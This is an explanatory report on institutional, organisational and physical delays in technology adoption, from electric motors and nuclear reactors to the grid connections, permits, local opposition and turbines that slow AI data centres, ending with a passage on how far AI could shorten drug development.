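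Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that if official statistics had counted the hidden investment that went with computer hardware and software, American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 would have been 15.9% higher. This large correction depends on inferring the value of unrecorded investment, largely from stock prices. The theory is also hard to test early on, because at the bottom of the J-curve a useful technology looks the same in the productivity statistics as one that doesn't work. And it can't explain why the slowdown began in the 1970s, when few firms had computers to reorganise around.

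Even so, the delay with computers was mostly organisational and partly technical, and hardly anyone was waiting for a permit. On the technical side, most office computers in 1987 were not connected to other firms' machines, so a shop that wanted to reorder stock automatically from its suppliers had to wait for better networks.

### Why did American reactors become so expensive?

A factory owner could simply buy a motor, but an electricity company needs a licence to build a nuclear reactor on a particular site. The cost and speed of building reactors have varied enormously between countries.

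Researchers usually compare nuclear plants by their "overnight" costs, which leave out interest, as if each plant had been built in a single night. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* gives these costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke, 2026) uses the same data for the comparison below, in 2010 dollars.

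| Country | Construction time | Overnight cost per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 40–60 months for plants finished in the 1960s, 150–200 months by the late 1970s | About $1,000 in the 1960s, up to nearly $11,000 for plants finished after 1979 |
| France | 65–90 months for its standard 900-megawatt series | Rose modestly within the series |
| South Korea | 50–58 months, then 72–79 for the latest and largest reactors | About $3,500 for the first reactor (begun 1972), $1,690 for two begun in 1997, up to $2,061 for the latest |

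Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, object that leaving interest out of these numbers hides much of the cost of delay. They also say that the French figures omit €10 billion of construction costs, and that the Korean figures come from the country's nuclear utility without an independent audit. By their reading, costs rose from the 1970s onwards in almost every country.

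These are serious objections to the claim that nuclear power has no tendency to become more expensive, but they weaken the comparison between countries less. The missing €10 billion would raise the French total by about 14%, whereas American costs rose roughly tenfold. Counting interest would make the American plants look even more expensive, because they took so long to build. South Korea is also no longer the only country to report falling costs. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?*, found that construction costs in China have declined since 2000, though outsiders have verified little of the cost data from either country.

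The case for blaming regulation for the American cost increase is strong for the 1970s. *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023), from IFP, a think tank that studies how to speed up construction, reports that the number of official guides on reactor design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Regulators often applied new requirements to plants that were already half built, so crews had to tear out finished work. A 1971 court ruling required an environmental review for every plant, which affected 88 reactors then between application and completion. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and more rules followed. The median reactor under construction at the time of the accident and finished later cost 2.8 times as much as earlier ones and took 2.2 times as long to build.

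The most detailed study of the costs supports a more mixed explanation. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) attributes 72% of the increase in the cost of one standard American design between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs, such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings on the site. Changing rules and poor management each caused some of this. According to a 1980 survey that IFP cites, building workers lost about 11 hours a week waiting for materials and tools, another 8 to overcrowding and clashes with other crews, and just under 6 redoing work. Only the rework points directly to changing requirements, although a rule change could also disrupt deliveries and crew schedules.

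Eash-Gates and colleagues studied the rising cost of the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor, from 1976 to 2017. They attribute 30% of the increase to disruption caused by inspectors and other safety staff on site, and another 30% to design changes, some of which also had safety motives. IFP wrongly says they attribute at least 30% of the increase in plant costs between 1976 and 1988 to regulation. Building the shell directly accounted for only 3 to 4% of the cost of a plant in the 1970s and 1980s. There is no reliable figure for regulation's share of the cost of a whole plant.

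Other facts limit how much regulation can explain. St. Lucie-2, a Florida reactor from the same troubled period, took only six years to build and cost $3,100 per kilowatt under the same national regulator. Koomey and colleagues point out that 40% of American cancellations came before Three Mile Island, so the accident was not the sole cause of the industry's decline. This doesn't rule out regulation as a cause, because the rules had been multiplying since 1971.

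The latest American reactors, two units at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, cost about $35 billion. The US Department of Energy blamed components that failed their tests, late deliveries, incomplete engineering and a workforce that had not built a reactor for thirty years. Those are mostly organisational problems, and the second unit cost less than the first. The regulator added an institutional problem in 2009, when it required a stronger containment building that could withstand an aircraft strike, seven years after the manufacturer had applied for design approval.

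Pielke concludes that the rise in American nuclear costs was a policy choice, and other countries did choose differently. France and South Korea each had one state-owned utility that repeatedly built much the same reactor, while American utilities bought dozens of designs from four manufacturers. No law stopped the Americans from settling on one design, but many competing companies would have had to agree, so this was an institutional limit too. Some of the extra spending also made plants safer. Designers had not considered earthquakes at all until a company proposed a plant near California's San Andreas fault, so prices in the 1960s were lower partly because the plants were unsafe.

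### Standard boxes and dockworkers

The shipping container needed hardly any new science. Marc Levinson's *The Box* (2006) describes how Malcom McLean, a former trucking company owner, sent 58 metal boxes from Newark to Houston on a converted tanker in April 1956. McLean's staff calculated that loading them had cost less than 16 cents a ton, compared with $5.83 for loose cargo. Yet regular container services across the Atlantic did not begin for another ten years.

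Shipping lines first had to agree on a standard container. McLean's company soon chose 35-foot containers, while Matson, which sailed between California and Hawaii, chose 24-foot ones. A ship or crane built for one size could not easily handle the other, and railways had little reason to buy wagons for either. American and then international committees argued from 1958 until about 1970 over lengths, strength, and the corner fittings that cranes grip. McLean helped by giving up his patent rights to a fitting. The committees settled on lengths of 10, 20, 30 and 40 feet, which matched neither company's containers.

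Dockworkers also had to agree, since most of their work was moving loose cargo by hand. On the American west coast, the union accepted machinery in 1960 in return for a fund of about $29 million, which paid for early retirement and guaranteed wages. New York's dockworkers won a guaranteed annual income a few years later. In London, the union refused to handle containers at the new terminal at Tilbury from 1968 until 1970. Much of the traffic went to Felixstowe, a small port outside the national dock labour scheme, which later became Britain's largest container port.

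The delay in container shipping was institutional, because it ended when many parties reached agreements. It was also fairly short. A worldwide standard was in place less than fifteen years after McLean's first voyage, whereas American factories, which needed nobody's agreement, took almost forty years to get half of their power from electric motors. Container shipping saved so much money on each ton that shipping lines could afford to compensate the people who stood to lose, which shortened the delay.

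### Are technologies spreading faster?

Motors, computers, reactors and containers are famous cases and may not be typical. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimates when 15 technologies reached each of 166 countries over the past two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. Newer technologies, such as mobile phones and the internet, arrived far sooner after their invention than older ones such as railways and telegraphs, which often took many decades.

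Part of the improvement may be a statistical artifact. A data set that ends in the 2000s cannot include countries that adopted a 1990 invention 45 years later, so the slowest adopters are missing. But the shift from decades to years is probably too large for this to explain entirely, and later estimates with more technologies also show shorter lags.

Electric motors entered American factories in 1883, one year after Edison began selling power, but the surge in productivity came more than 35 years later. AI also spread quickly, reaching in two years a level of use that took the internet about five, according to *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025). Such figures measure how soon people try a technology, and a factory that had bolted a motor onto its old shafts would have counted as a user too.

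Comin and Hobijn's average also does not separate the causes of delay. A country might adopt late because it was poor, it had no engineers, or its government kept foreign firms out. Appel and colleagues mention that electricity took over 30 years to reach farm households after it reached American cities. No public decision caused this delay, which arose mainly because lines to scattered farms were unprofitable, but it ended when the federal government began lending money for them in the 1930s.

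### A vaccine in eleven months

Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020. Within days, the American company Moderna had settled on the design of its vaccine. The US drug regulator authorised the first vaccine, made by Pfizer and BioNTech, on 11 December. Vaccines had usually taken around ten years to develop, and the fastest until then, for mumps, took about four years in the 1960s.

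Since design took only days, almost all of the eleven months went to testing, manufacturing and approval. Companies and governments saved time mainly by overlapping steps they would normally do in sequence. Pfizer merged the second and third stages of its human trials. Moderna began testing in people in March while some animal studies were still under way. Governments paid for factories and ordered hundreds of millions of doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, so production could start early. European regulators reviewed data as it arrived instead of waiting for a complete application.

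The American regulator accepted less safety data than usual but still insisted on large randomised trials, with about 44,000 volunteers for Pfizer's vaccine and 30,000 for Moderna's. It issued an emergency authorisation based on about two months of safety data after the final dose, while a full licence would normally need at least six. Pfizer obtained a full licence in August 2021. An existing law also protected manufacturers from most lawsuits. Some of the remaining time was physically unavoidable, because volunteers had to wait three or four weeks between doses, and researchers then had to wait for enough of them to catch the disease.

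So much of the usual ten years could be cut. Companies usually run trials one after another because they don't want to pay for a late-stage trial or a factory if the product might fail early on. Public money removed that risk, which was more financial and organisational than legal. The emergency also made agreement easy, since every month of delay visibly led to more deaths and nearly everyone stood to gain. A power line or a housing estate is unlikely to create the same urgency. Even in the emergency, giving out the vaccine was harder than approving it. American officials had aimed for 20 million vaccinations by the end of December 2020, but fewer than 3 million people had received a dose by then. Further advances in vaccine design would not have prevented this failure of state capacity.

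### Permission, and help from the technology itself

Much of the delay in these cases was organisational or technical, and politics mattered most where a technology needed permission repeatedly. Factory owners put off buying new plants and offices took years to change their procedures, but nobody was stopping them. Reactor builders needed a new licence and a new environmental review at every site, and each one gave opponents and regulators another chance to change the plan. Container shipping falls in between, because shipping lines had to bargain over labour port by port but needed only one set of standards. A vaccine needs just one approval for a whole country, which may be why a determined government could speed it up so much. Four or five cases can't establish a rule, and France licensed dozens of reactors without American delays, though it had a central authority that could make one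 decision apply to many sites.

If AI follows this pattern, the institutional thesis will hold for reactors, power lines and housing, but much less so for office work. Jones observes that electricity and computers changed the economy over about 50 years and infers that AI may take longer than people expect, but governments were not the obstacle for most of that time.

One objection to using any of these histories is that an AI system, unlike an electric motor, might be able to plan its own introduction. Appel and colleagues credit the economist Anton Korinek with a version of this point. In the past, skilled workers had to figure out how to use a new technology in each new setting. AI might do that work itself and so spread faster.

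The objection is strongest for the kind of delay in the J-curve example, where ten employees spent two years redesigning procedures, which cost the firm $2 million in lost output. If AI did nine-tenths of that work, the firm could finish in about ten weeks and lose only $0.2 million. Firms still needed years to reorganise around computers, even though the internet delivered software and instructions for using it. But this is only a partial precedent, because that software could not study a particular firm and propose a new way of running it.

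Better advice would have helped less with electricity. By 1901 engineers already knew what a motor on each machine could do and had published the results, but most factories waited another twenty years because their old plants still worked and weren't worth scrapping. AI runs on computers and networks that firms already own, an advantage Appel and colleagues also mention, so an office has much less to scrap than a steam-age factory had. A warehouse built around human workers may be more like the old factory if robots need a different building.

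On reactor projects, AI could make large savings by checking drawings for pipes that run through beams, keeping the enormous quality records, and scheduling crews so that they don't spend 11 hours a week waiting for tools. But it would not stop a regulator from changing the requirements halfway through construction, just as planning software could not have won the London dockers' consent at Tilbury. The forty years that electricity took are therefore a poor guide to the pace of AI in offices, where most of the waiting was of a kind that AI could shorten. The objection applies much less to American reactors, unless AI also changes how governments make decisions.

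## What is delaying data centres and the power they need?

Firms can use an AI model over their existing networks, but the data centre that runs it needs land, a building and as much electricity as a city. Like a nuclear reactor, it also needs separate permission for each site. *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Gillett, 2026) argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centres but struggles to connect them to the grid. The best-known US data centre is the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, a joint venture led by OpenAI and the investor SoftBank. It will draw up to 1.2 gigawatts, about as much as a large reactor produces, and cost well over $40 billion.

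### From a field to a running data centre

Suppose a developer buys farmland for a 300-megawatt data centre. The county usually has to hold public hearings and then rezone the land. The state has to issue an air permit, because even a data centre that takes all its power from the grid keeps diesel generators for blackouts. The utility studies whether its network can carry the new load, then builds any missing lines and substations.

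| Step | Typical duration | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning decision | 3–18 months | Institutional |
| Environmental and air permits | 6–18 months | Institutional |
| Utility's study of the new load | 6–24 months | Mostly organisational |
| New lines and substations | 2–5 years | Physical, and institutional where a line needs permits and land |
| Transformers and high-voltage circuit breakers | 2–3 years | Physical |
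| Construction of the data centre | 1–2 years | Physical |

The figures for equipment waits come from the industry newsletter Energy Central. The other durations are rough ranges for large American sites and vary widely between counties and utilities. Dominion Energy, which serves northern Virginia, told developers in 2024 that its largest new connections could take up to seven years.

Many of these steps overlap. Suppose the developer applies to the county, the state and the utility on the day it buys the land, and all three take a year. Construction takes another 18 months, so the building is ready in month 30. The utility orders a transformer in month 12 and receives it in month 42. Its new power line needs a state permit and the consent of landowners along the route, and isn't ready until month 48. The finished building therefore sits unused for 18 months. Faster construction would not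 open it any sooner, and instant permission for the line would save only six months, because the transformer would still not arrive until month 42.

Developers can shorten the wait by ordering transformers before they have permission to build, much as governments paid for vaccine factories before the trials had finished. However, they risk ending up with expensive equipment and nowhere to put it.

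Companies typically ask for power within about two years, according to *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh told Osmonbekov that 50 to 60% of data centre projects would miss the one to two years their owners hope for. Those targets are ambitious, and many of the projects that miss them will still open.

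### Why does the queue for power plants back up?

In the United States, a company that wants to connect a new power plant to the grid must first join an interconnection queue, the list of projects waiting for the grid operator to study them. The operator works out how the plant would change the flow of power and what new equipment the grid would need, and then assigns its cost. If the company accepts, it signs an interconnection agreement with the operator.

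A power line might have room for 300 megawatts when three developers each apply to connect a 200-megawatt solar farm. The first farm fits. The second would overload the line, so its developer must pay for a $60 million upgrade, which would also make room for the third. The second developer finds this too expensive and withdraws. Now the third farm would overload the line, so the operator has to redo its study and charge its developer for the upgrade, and that developer may well withdraw too. In a queue of hundreds of projects, one withdrawal can change the study results for every project behind it.

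Developers also had good reason to file too many applications, because a place in the queue used to be cheap and applying was often the only way to find out what a connection would cost. Of the capacity that developers applied to connect between 2000 and 2020, 13% was running by the end of 2025 and 75% had been withdrawn. These figures come from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's July 2026 data, as summarised by the American Public Power Association. More than 40% of projects drop out even after signing an agreement.

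Successful projects wait longer than they used to. The table combines Gillett's figures for 2005 and 2023 with those in Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up 2025 Edition* (2025). For 2025, Advanced Energy United's *Generator Interconnection Progress Report* (2026) gives five years, while Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) gives five and a half. The 2026 figure is also from Interconnection.fyi, a company that tracks the queues.

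| Year the plant began operating | Median wait since its application |
|---|---|
| 2005 | Under 20 months |
| 2008 | 22 months |
| 2015 | 36 months |
| 2023 and 2024 | 55 months |
| 2025 | 60–66 months |
| 2026, first half | About 58 months |

Well over three of the five years pass before the developer has a signed agreement. The operator could address some causes of this delay itself, by hiring more engineers or automating its studies, but it needs approval from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to change which projects go first and who pays.

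Texas, whose main grid is largely outside FERC's control, shows how much the rules for connecting power plants affect delays. Elsewhere, a new plant usually waits until the grid has been strengthened enough to carry its output at the busiest times. Texas connects the plant after local upgrades and orders it to cut its output whenever the lines are full. This saves about two years, according to a Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee document promoting a bill to copy the approach. Texas buys the same transformers as everyone else, so most of the time saved is probably due to institutional differences, though some may be due to Texas's open land and single state regulator. In exchange for the faster connection, plants lose sales when the lines are full.

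### Have the reforms shortened the wait?

In 2023 FERC ordered grid operators to study projects in groups instead of one at a time, and to charge developers more to enter the queue or withdraw from it late. The rules took effect in most regions in 2024. They can hardly explain the shorter wait in 2026, because a plant that opened that spring after a 4.8-year wait had applied in 2021, before the order.

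Withdrawals are an earlier sign of the reform's effect. Projects withdrawn in the first half of 2026 had spent a median of 21 months in the queue, compared with 35 months in 2025 and 40 in 2024. Interconnection.fyi attributes the drop to the reform, which was designed to make weak projects leave sooner. About a quarter of the 2026 withdrawals were applications from 2022 and 2023 that PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, had removed in bulk. Without them, the median would probably have been even lower.

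Tax policy is a rival explanation. The same company's *Check out the Latest LBNL Queued Up Data (through EOY 2025)* attributes part of the record withdrawals of late 2025 to that year's tax law, which cut credits for wind and solar power. A solar developer who applied in 2024 and withdrew after losing the credit would lower the median, as would a successful reform. Berkeley Lab thinks it is too early to judge.

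The queue shrank from nearly 2,600 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 2,061 two years later, which is still more than the roughly 1,300 gigawatts of all existing American power plants. Queues shrank in 2025 in every region except Texas and the Southwest Power Pool, which covers the central plains. The Southwest Power Pool's queue grew from 131 gigawatts in 2023 to 188 in 2025, then fell to 172 in 2026, according to S&P Global (2026). Gas projects waiting across the country grew by 86% in 2025, while solar, wind and storage all declined.

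PJM has also opened a faster review track. From 31 July 2026, it considers up to ten requests a year from power plants larger than 250 megawatts. This helps the plants it selects, but the others wait longer unless PJM also studies more projects in total.

The federal government has also tried to speed up permits. In May 2025 the Supreme Court narrowed what federal environmental reviews must cover, and in July President Trump ordered agencies to speed up reviews for large data centres. Neither change helps much with a data centre on private land, which usually needs no federal review and depends on the county, the state and the utility.

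### Large users wait in a different queue

A data centre's developer joins the generators' queue only if the project includes a power plant that will feed the grid. Otherwise the developer asks the local utility for service and joins its separate queue for large users. The two queues are connected because a utility can't safely promise power from plants that are still waiting to connect.

The lists of large users requesting power are even less reliable than those of generators. According to the small news site Clean Power Press (2026), requests in Texas had reached 226 gigawatts by June 2026, more than two and a half times the highest demand the state's grid had met by 2025. A company looking for a site may ask several utilities for power and build only once, so planners can't tell which lines they will need. If a utility builds a line for a data centre that is never built, its other customers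 pay for it.

Utilities have responded by asking developers for more money up front. A 2025 Texas law required the state's regulator to write disclosure rules for large users by December 2026. Interconnection.fyi's *Queue Update* describes the regulator's further proposal that utilities stop spreading the cost of connecting these users over all customers. Virginia's chief energy officer asked for large users to be studied in groups, as FERC already required for generators. FERC issued its own order on large users in 2026, which is too new to have had a measurable effect.

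Some of the delay comes from lost practice rather than rules. Rob Gramlich, who runs the consulting firm Grid Strategies, told Osmonbekov that the industry "got out of practice" at building after 25 years of little growth in demand. American reactor builders had the same problem, and it should gradually ease as the industry builds more.

### Turbines, transformers and electricians

Faster permits also mean more buyers competing for gas turbines from the same few factories. GE Vernova, one of three companies that make most of the world's large gas turbines, had about 80 gigawatts on order or reserved at the end of 2025 and planned to make about 20 gigawatts a year. A new customer could therefore expect to wait about four years, unless earlier customers cancelled. The manufacturers have been slow to expand because the last American boom in gas plants, around 2000, collapsed and left them with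 idle factories.

Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, says that shortages of skilled labour threaten even the largest technology companies' projects. An electrician's apprenticeship takes four or five years, so at first higher wages mostly move electricians between sites. AI could help plan their work, but people still have to install the cables.

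These limits count as physical under the sorting test, since more factories and trained workers would end them. But uncertain rules can prolong an equipment shortage, because a manufacturer deciding whether to build a turbine factory has to guess how many gas plants regulators will allow in the 2030s.

### Forty votes against one

Local opposition to data centres grew quickly in 2026. In an Embold Research poll, 71% of Americans opposed a data centre in their area, up from 42% the summer before (Korolov, 2026, *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting*). Electricity bills are the main complaint. Korolov cites an academic projection that data centres will raise average electricity costs by 6 to 29% by 2030, and by as much as 57% in some states.

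In July New York became the first state to halt new large data centres, with a one-year moratorium. During that year, its government will study their effects and work to make them pay more for their power or supply their own. Another 127 American jurisdictions already had similar moratoria. The monitoring group Data Center Watch counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that opposition or other obstacles blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026, roughly as much as in all of 2025. The count combines cancelled and postponed projects, so it doesn't show how much was permanently lost.

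On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). They voted against data centres in 40 of these (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) counts thirteen states instead of ten, and describes ten Ohio cities and villages that all voted to change their charters, several by more than 70%. Pollution was among voters' concerns (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*).

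Opponents put these measures on the ballot where they expected to win, so the 40-to-1 result overstates national opposition, though the Embold survey also indicates opposition. Some of the Ohio towns acted before any project had been proposed there.

The same day's elections for state offices may matter more, since a town can ban data centres only within its own borders. Democrats won control of Georgia's utility commission for the first time since 1996. The next governors of Georgia and Maine have called for a pause in construction, and the governor-elect of Texas campaigned for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions.

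These are political limits in the strict sense, because organised residents keep them in place. Residents can reasonably complain if they pay for a grid that serves somebody else. Rules like the one proposed in Texas might weaken the opposition by making data centres cover their own grid costs, but they wouldn't satisfy people who object to the noise or fumes.

### Why pay so much to avoid waiting?

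If the Abilene campus costs $40 billion and is written off over six years, it costs $6.7 billion a year before electricity. Running it at full capacity adds about $0.5 billion a year at $50 per megawatt-hour, so doubling the price of power would raise the total by only 7%. A company in this position will accept a higher price for electricity if it can have it a year earlier.

The most common way to bypass the grid is to burn gas on site. Small turbines and engines waste more fuel than a large power station, but they often arrive sooner, and the data centre can start running while the utility is still building.

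Another way to get connected sooner is to use less power when the grid is under the most strain. A grid has to be large enough for the hottest afternoons and coldest mornings, so it has spare capacity for most of the year. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University calculated in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025) that existing American power systems could serve 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new users gave up 0.25% of their electricity, at the hours of greatest strain. For the Abilene campus, 0.25% of the yearly cost of the hardware is about $17 million, which is small compared with the cost of waiting. The calculation covers power stations but not local lines, which may be full for other reasons. Utilities have begun to offer service on these terms. Gramlich says that some data centres may have to choose between a connection that the utility can interrupt and a wait of years for full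 service.

Developers can also build in a friendlier county, another state or another country. OpenAI and its partners, for example, announced a large campus in Abu Dhabi in 2025.

### The turbines at Southaven

Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, used two of these methods at once. Its Colossus 2 data centre is in Memphis, Tennessee, but the gas turbines that power it are across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Epoch AI, a research group, ranked Colossus 2 as the world's largest operating AI data centre in September 2026, with an estimated 946 megawatts of power for its computers.

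In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that its gas turbines would need no air permit. The regulator considered them mobile because they sat on trailers, and temporary because they would stay for less than a year. xAI began installing them the next month. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act, a federal law that lets private citizens take polluters to court. In its complaint, the NAACP counted at least 27 turbines with a combined capacity of 495 megawatts, according to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026). It estimated that the turbines could release some 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year.

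Meanwhile, xAI was applying for permits for a permanent plant of 41 turbines. Everyone who spoke at a public hearing in Southaven opposed it. Three weeks later, on 10 March 2026, the state's permit board unanimously approved the plant, with conditions on pollution controls, the Mississippi Free Press reported. The company put the plant's capacity at 1.2 gigawatts, according to Oladimeji (2026). The NAACP and two other groups also appealed against that permit.

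In May the plaintiffs asked the judge to shut down the temporary turbines. They argued that the turbines were not mobile, since each weighs 200,000 pounds and is over 100 feet long, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down* (2026). By June there were 57 turbines. The company told the court that a sudden loss of power would largely stop its chatbot, Grok, according to MLex's *X Corp. moves to dismiss US case over gas turbines in Mississippi* (2026).

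The federal government took xAI's side, and the Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed. Mississippi Today's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) reports that a Pentagon official told the court the military had used Grok in recent attacks on Iran and needed xAI to keep improving it. On 19 October Judge Debra Brown let the department join but ruled that the Clean Air Act gives the government no right to end a citizens' suit on its own, according to *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) by Earthjustice, which helps represent the plaintiffs. The department then filed its own claim against the NAACP, seeking a declaration that it can end the suit, according to Moltzen's *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (2026).

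On 30 October Brown refused xAI's request to throw out the case. She ruled that the turbines are not exempt as mobile sources under the federal rules Mississippi had adopted. She accepted that the state had told xAI otherwise, but held that this did not bind the court. The ruling lets the suit continue but doesn't order xAI to stop the turbines. The company expects to finish its permanent plant in early 2027, so it may no longer need the temporary turbines by the time the case ends.

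The law allows penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. The maximum for a year would be about $45 million if the court counted one violation a day, or $1.2 billion if it counted each of the 27 turbines separately. At Abilene's prices, the hardware that 495 megawatts can run costs roughly $16 billion, or $2.7 billion a year, so leaving it idle for a year would cost more than even the larger penalty. The air permit has so far been a legal and financial risk for xAI rather than a delay, but only because the state's regulator interpreted the rules as xAI did. The people of Southaven have lived with the noise and fumes since the summer of 2025.

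### China builds ten times as much

China added roughly 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, according to its National Energy Administration, while American developers added about 53 gigawatts, according to the US Energy Information Administration. More than half of China's new capacity was solar panels, which on average produce only about an eighth of their rated output, so these figures somewhat overstate China's lead. Electricity consumption is a fairer measure, and China's rose by about 500 terawatt-hours in 2025, slightly more than all the world's data centres used.

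China and the United States differ more in how long power lines take before construction than during it. China's government listed a 2,080-kilometre line from the Baihetan dam to Jiangsu province as a priority project in 2018. Construction started in late 2020, and the line opened in July 2022. The developer of SunZia, a line less than half as long between New Mexico and Arizona, began planning in 2006 but did not start construction until 2023. Agencies and landowners argued over the route for most of that time.

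Some of China's advantage is organisational, because its state-owned grid companies never stopped building and so stayed in practice. But some is institutional, because a central authority can settle a route on behalf of every province and landowners have little chance of stopping it in court. Similar conditions helped France to build reactors.

Yet China's plentiful electricity has not given it the most computing power for AI. American export controls restrict which chips Chinese firms can buy, and a shortage of good chips limits a data centre as much as a shortage of electricity does.

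### Have the delays reduced the total?

Despite these delays, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, as Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026). The delays may still matter even with this growth of 2.5 times a year.

But a steady growth rate can't settle the question. If every data centre in the world opened six months later than it otherwise would, computing power would still double every nine months, but there would be 37% less of it at any given date. A delay would slow growth only if it kept getting longer. Growth has slowed from about sixfold in 2023, but the base was much smaller then, and the makers of chips and memory also had trouble keeping up.

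Epoch AI's measure also counts chips when they are sold, which may be well before anyone installs them. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that the company had chips in storage because it lacked powered buildings to put them in. Companies would stop buying chips if most of them sat in storage for long.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) says that slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment, chip packaging and memory are limiting the growth of data centres. Its World Energy Outlook of November 2026, as Asianet Newsable reports in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, projects that data centres will use 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, about twice as much as in 2025. AI accounts for about three quarters of the increase, or an extra 44 gigawatts running around the clock. Planned projects in Texas, northern Virginia, Denmark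 and Finland far exceed what their grids can support, and the agency expects some will never be built.

Gillett cites a higher projection from Epoch AI and an energy research institute, that AI will reach 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030 if the growth of 2025 continues. The two projections are closer than they look, because 100 gigawatts is a maximum that data centres rarely draw, and the IEA's 44 gigawatts is in addition to what AI used in 2025. Still, only the IEA's projection allows for obstacles to growth.

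Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) questions whether power is the binding limit. It argues that electricity is a small part of the cost of AI, so companies can afford gas turbines, solar panels with batteries, or whatever else gets them running. This fits the calculations for Abilene and xAI's behaviour in Southaven. The argument is weaker after about 2027, when all turbine buyers will be bidding for the output of the same few factories.

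The effect of blocking a data centre depends heavily on which of the IEA's shortages is tightest. If chips are scarcer than power, blocking a site in Ohio doesn't reduce the world's total computing power, because its chips go to Texas or Abu Dhabi instead. If power is scarcer, every lost site leaves some chips in storage. The evidence from 2024 to 2026 fits the first case better, since chip sales kept growing at the same pace while moratoria spread and queues lengthened. The delays have mostly moved AI computing power and raised its price. They have probably also set it back by some months, though nobody has measured how many.

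In the economists' terms, sites for data centres are close substitutes, so a single refusal is not a weak link as long as developers can build elsewhere. A ban in one Ohio village has almost no effect on the industry, and New York's moratorium has little. A ban in Texas would have a larger effect, because Texas connects power plants about two years faster than other states and has more of them waiting to be built than any other organised electricity market in the country.

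## What happens when AI reaches medicine, roads and law?

A company that can't build a data centre in Ohio can try Texas, but anyone who wants to sell a new drug to Americans needs approval from a single agency, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Radiology, driverless cars and legal advice also need official permission. In each case, somebody has to show that the work is safe, or a licensed person has to take responsibility for it.

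### From a target to the pharmacy

Drug developers start with a target, usually a protein that seems to drive a disease, and look for a molecule that changes its behaviour. They test the best candidate in cells and animals, then ask the FDA for permission to try it in people. Human testing has three phases.

| Stage | Purpose | Average duration | Share that moves on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Safety and dose, in 20 to 100 people | 2.3 years | 52% |
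| Phase II | First evidence that it works, in up to several hundred patients | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase III | Proof of benefit, in 300 to 3,000 patients | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Regulatory review | Decision on approval | 1.3 years | 91% |

The durations cover 2011 to 2020 and appear in *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*. The success rates come from the industry association BIO, and multiplying them gives the 7.9% chance of approval that BIO (2021) reports for a drug entering Phase I. Development has not become faster since. According to the trade magazine Applied Clinical Trials (2026), the total time in clinical development was 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025.

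OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026) puts the path from research to approval at 12 to 15 years. Trials and review take about 10.5 years, which leaves 1.5 to 4.5 years for the earlier work. If AI made all of that earlier work instant, a 12-year path would be about 1.14 times as fast and a 15-year path about 1.43 times as fast.

Even that is optimistic, because animal tests take time. Insilico Medicine, an AI drug company, reported that it took 18 months to find a target for a lung disease and choose a candidate drug, and just under 30 months in total to reach Phase I. Animal tests and other preparation took about a year. Including that year, a 15-year path shrinks to 11.5 years, which is 1.3 times as fast.

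This calculation follows one successful drug, but most drugs fail. If a hundred drugs enter Phase I and each stage takes the average time, they spend a combined 470 years or so in trials and produce eight approvals, or 59 years of trials per approved drug. If better science doubled the success rate in Phase II, the same hundred would produce 16 approvals at 33 years of trials each, although no single trial would be shorter. Real totals are lower, since companies stop many failing drugs early. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), a paper led by the chemist Andreas Bender, also finds that improving success around Phase II would help more than an equal improvement elsewhere.

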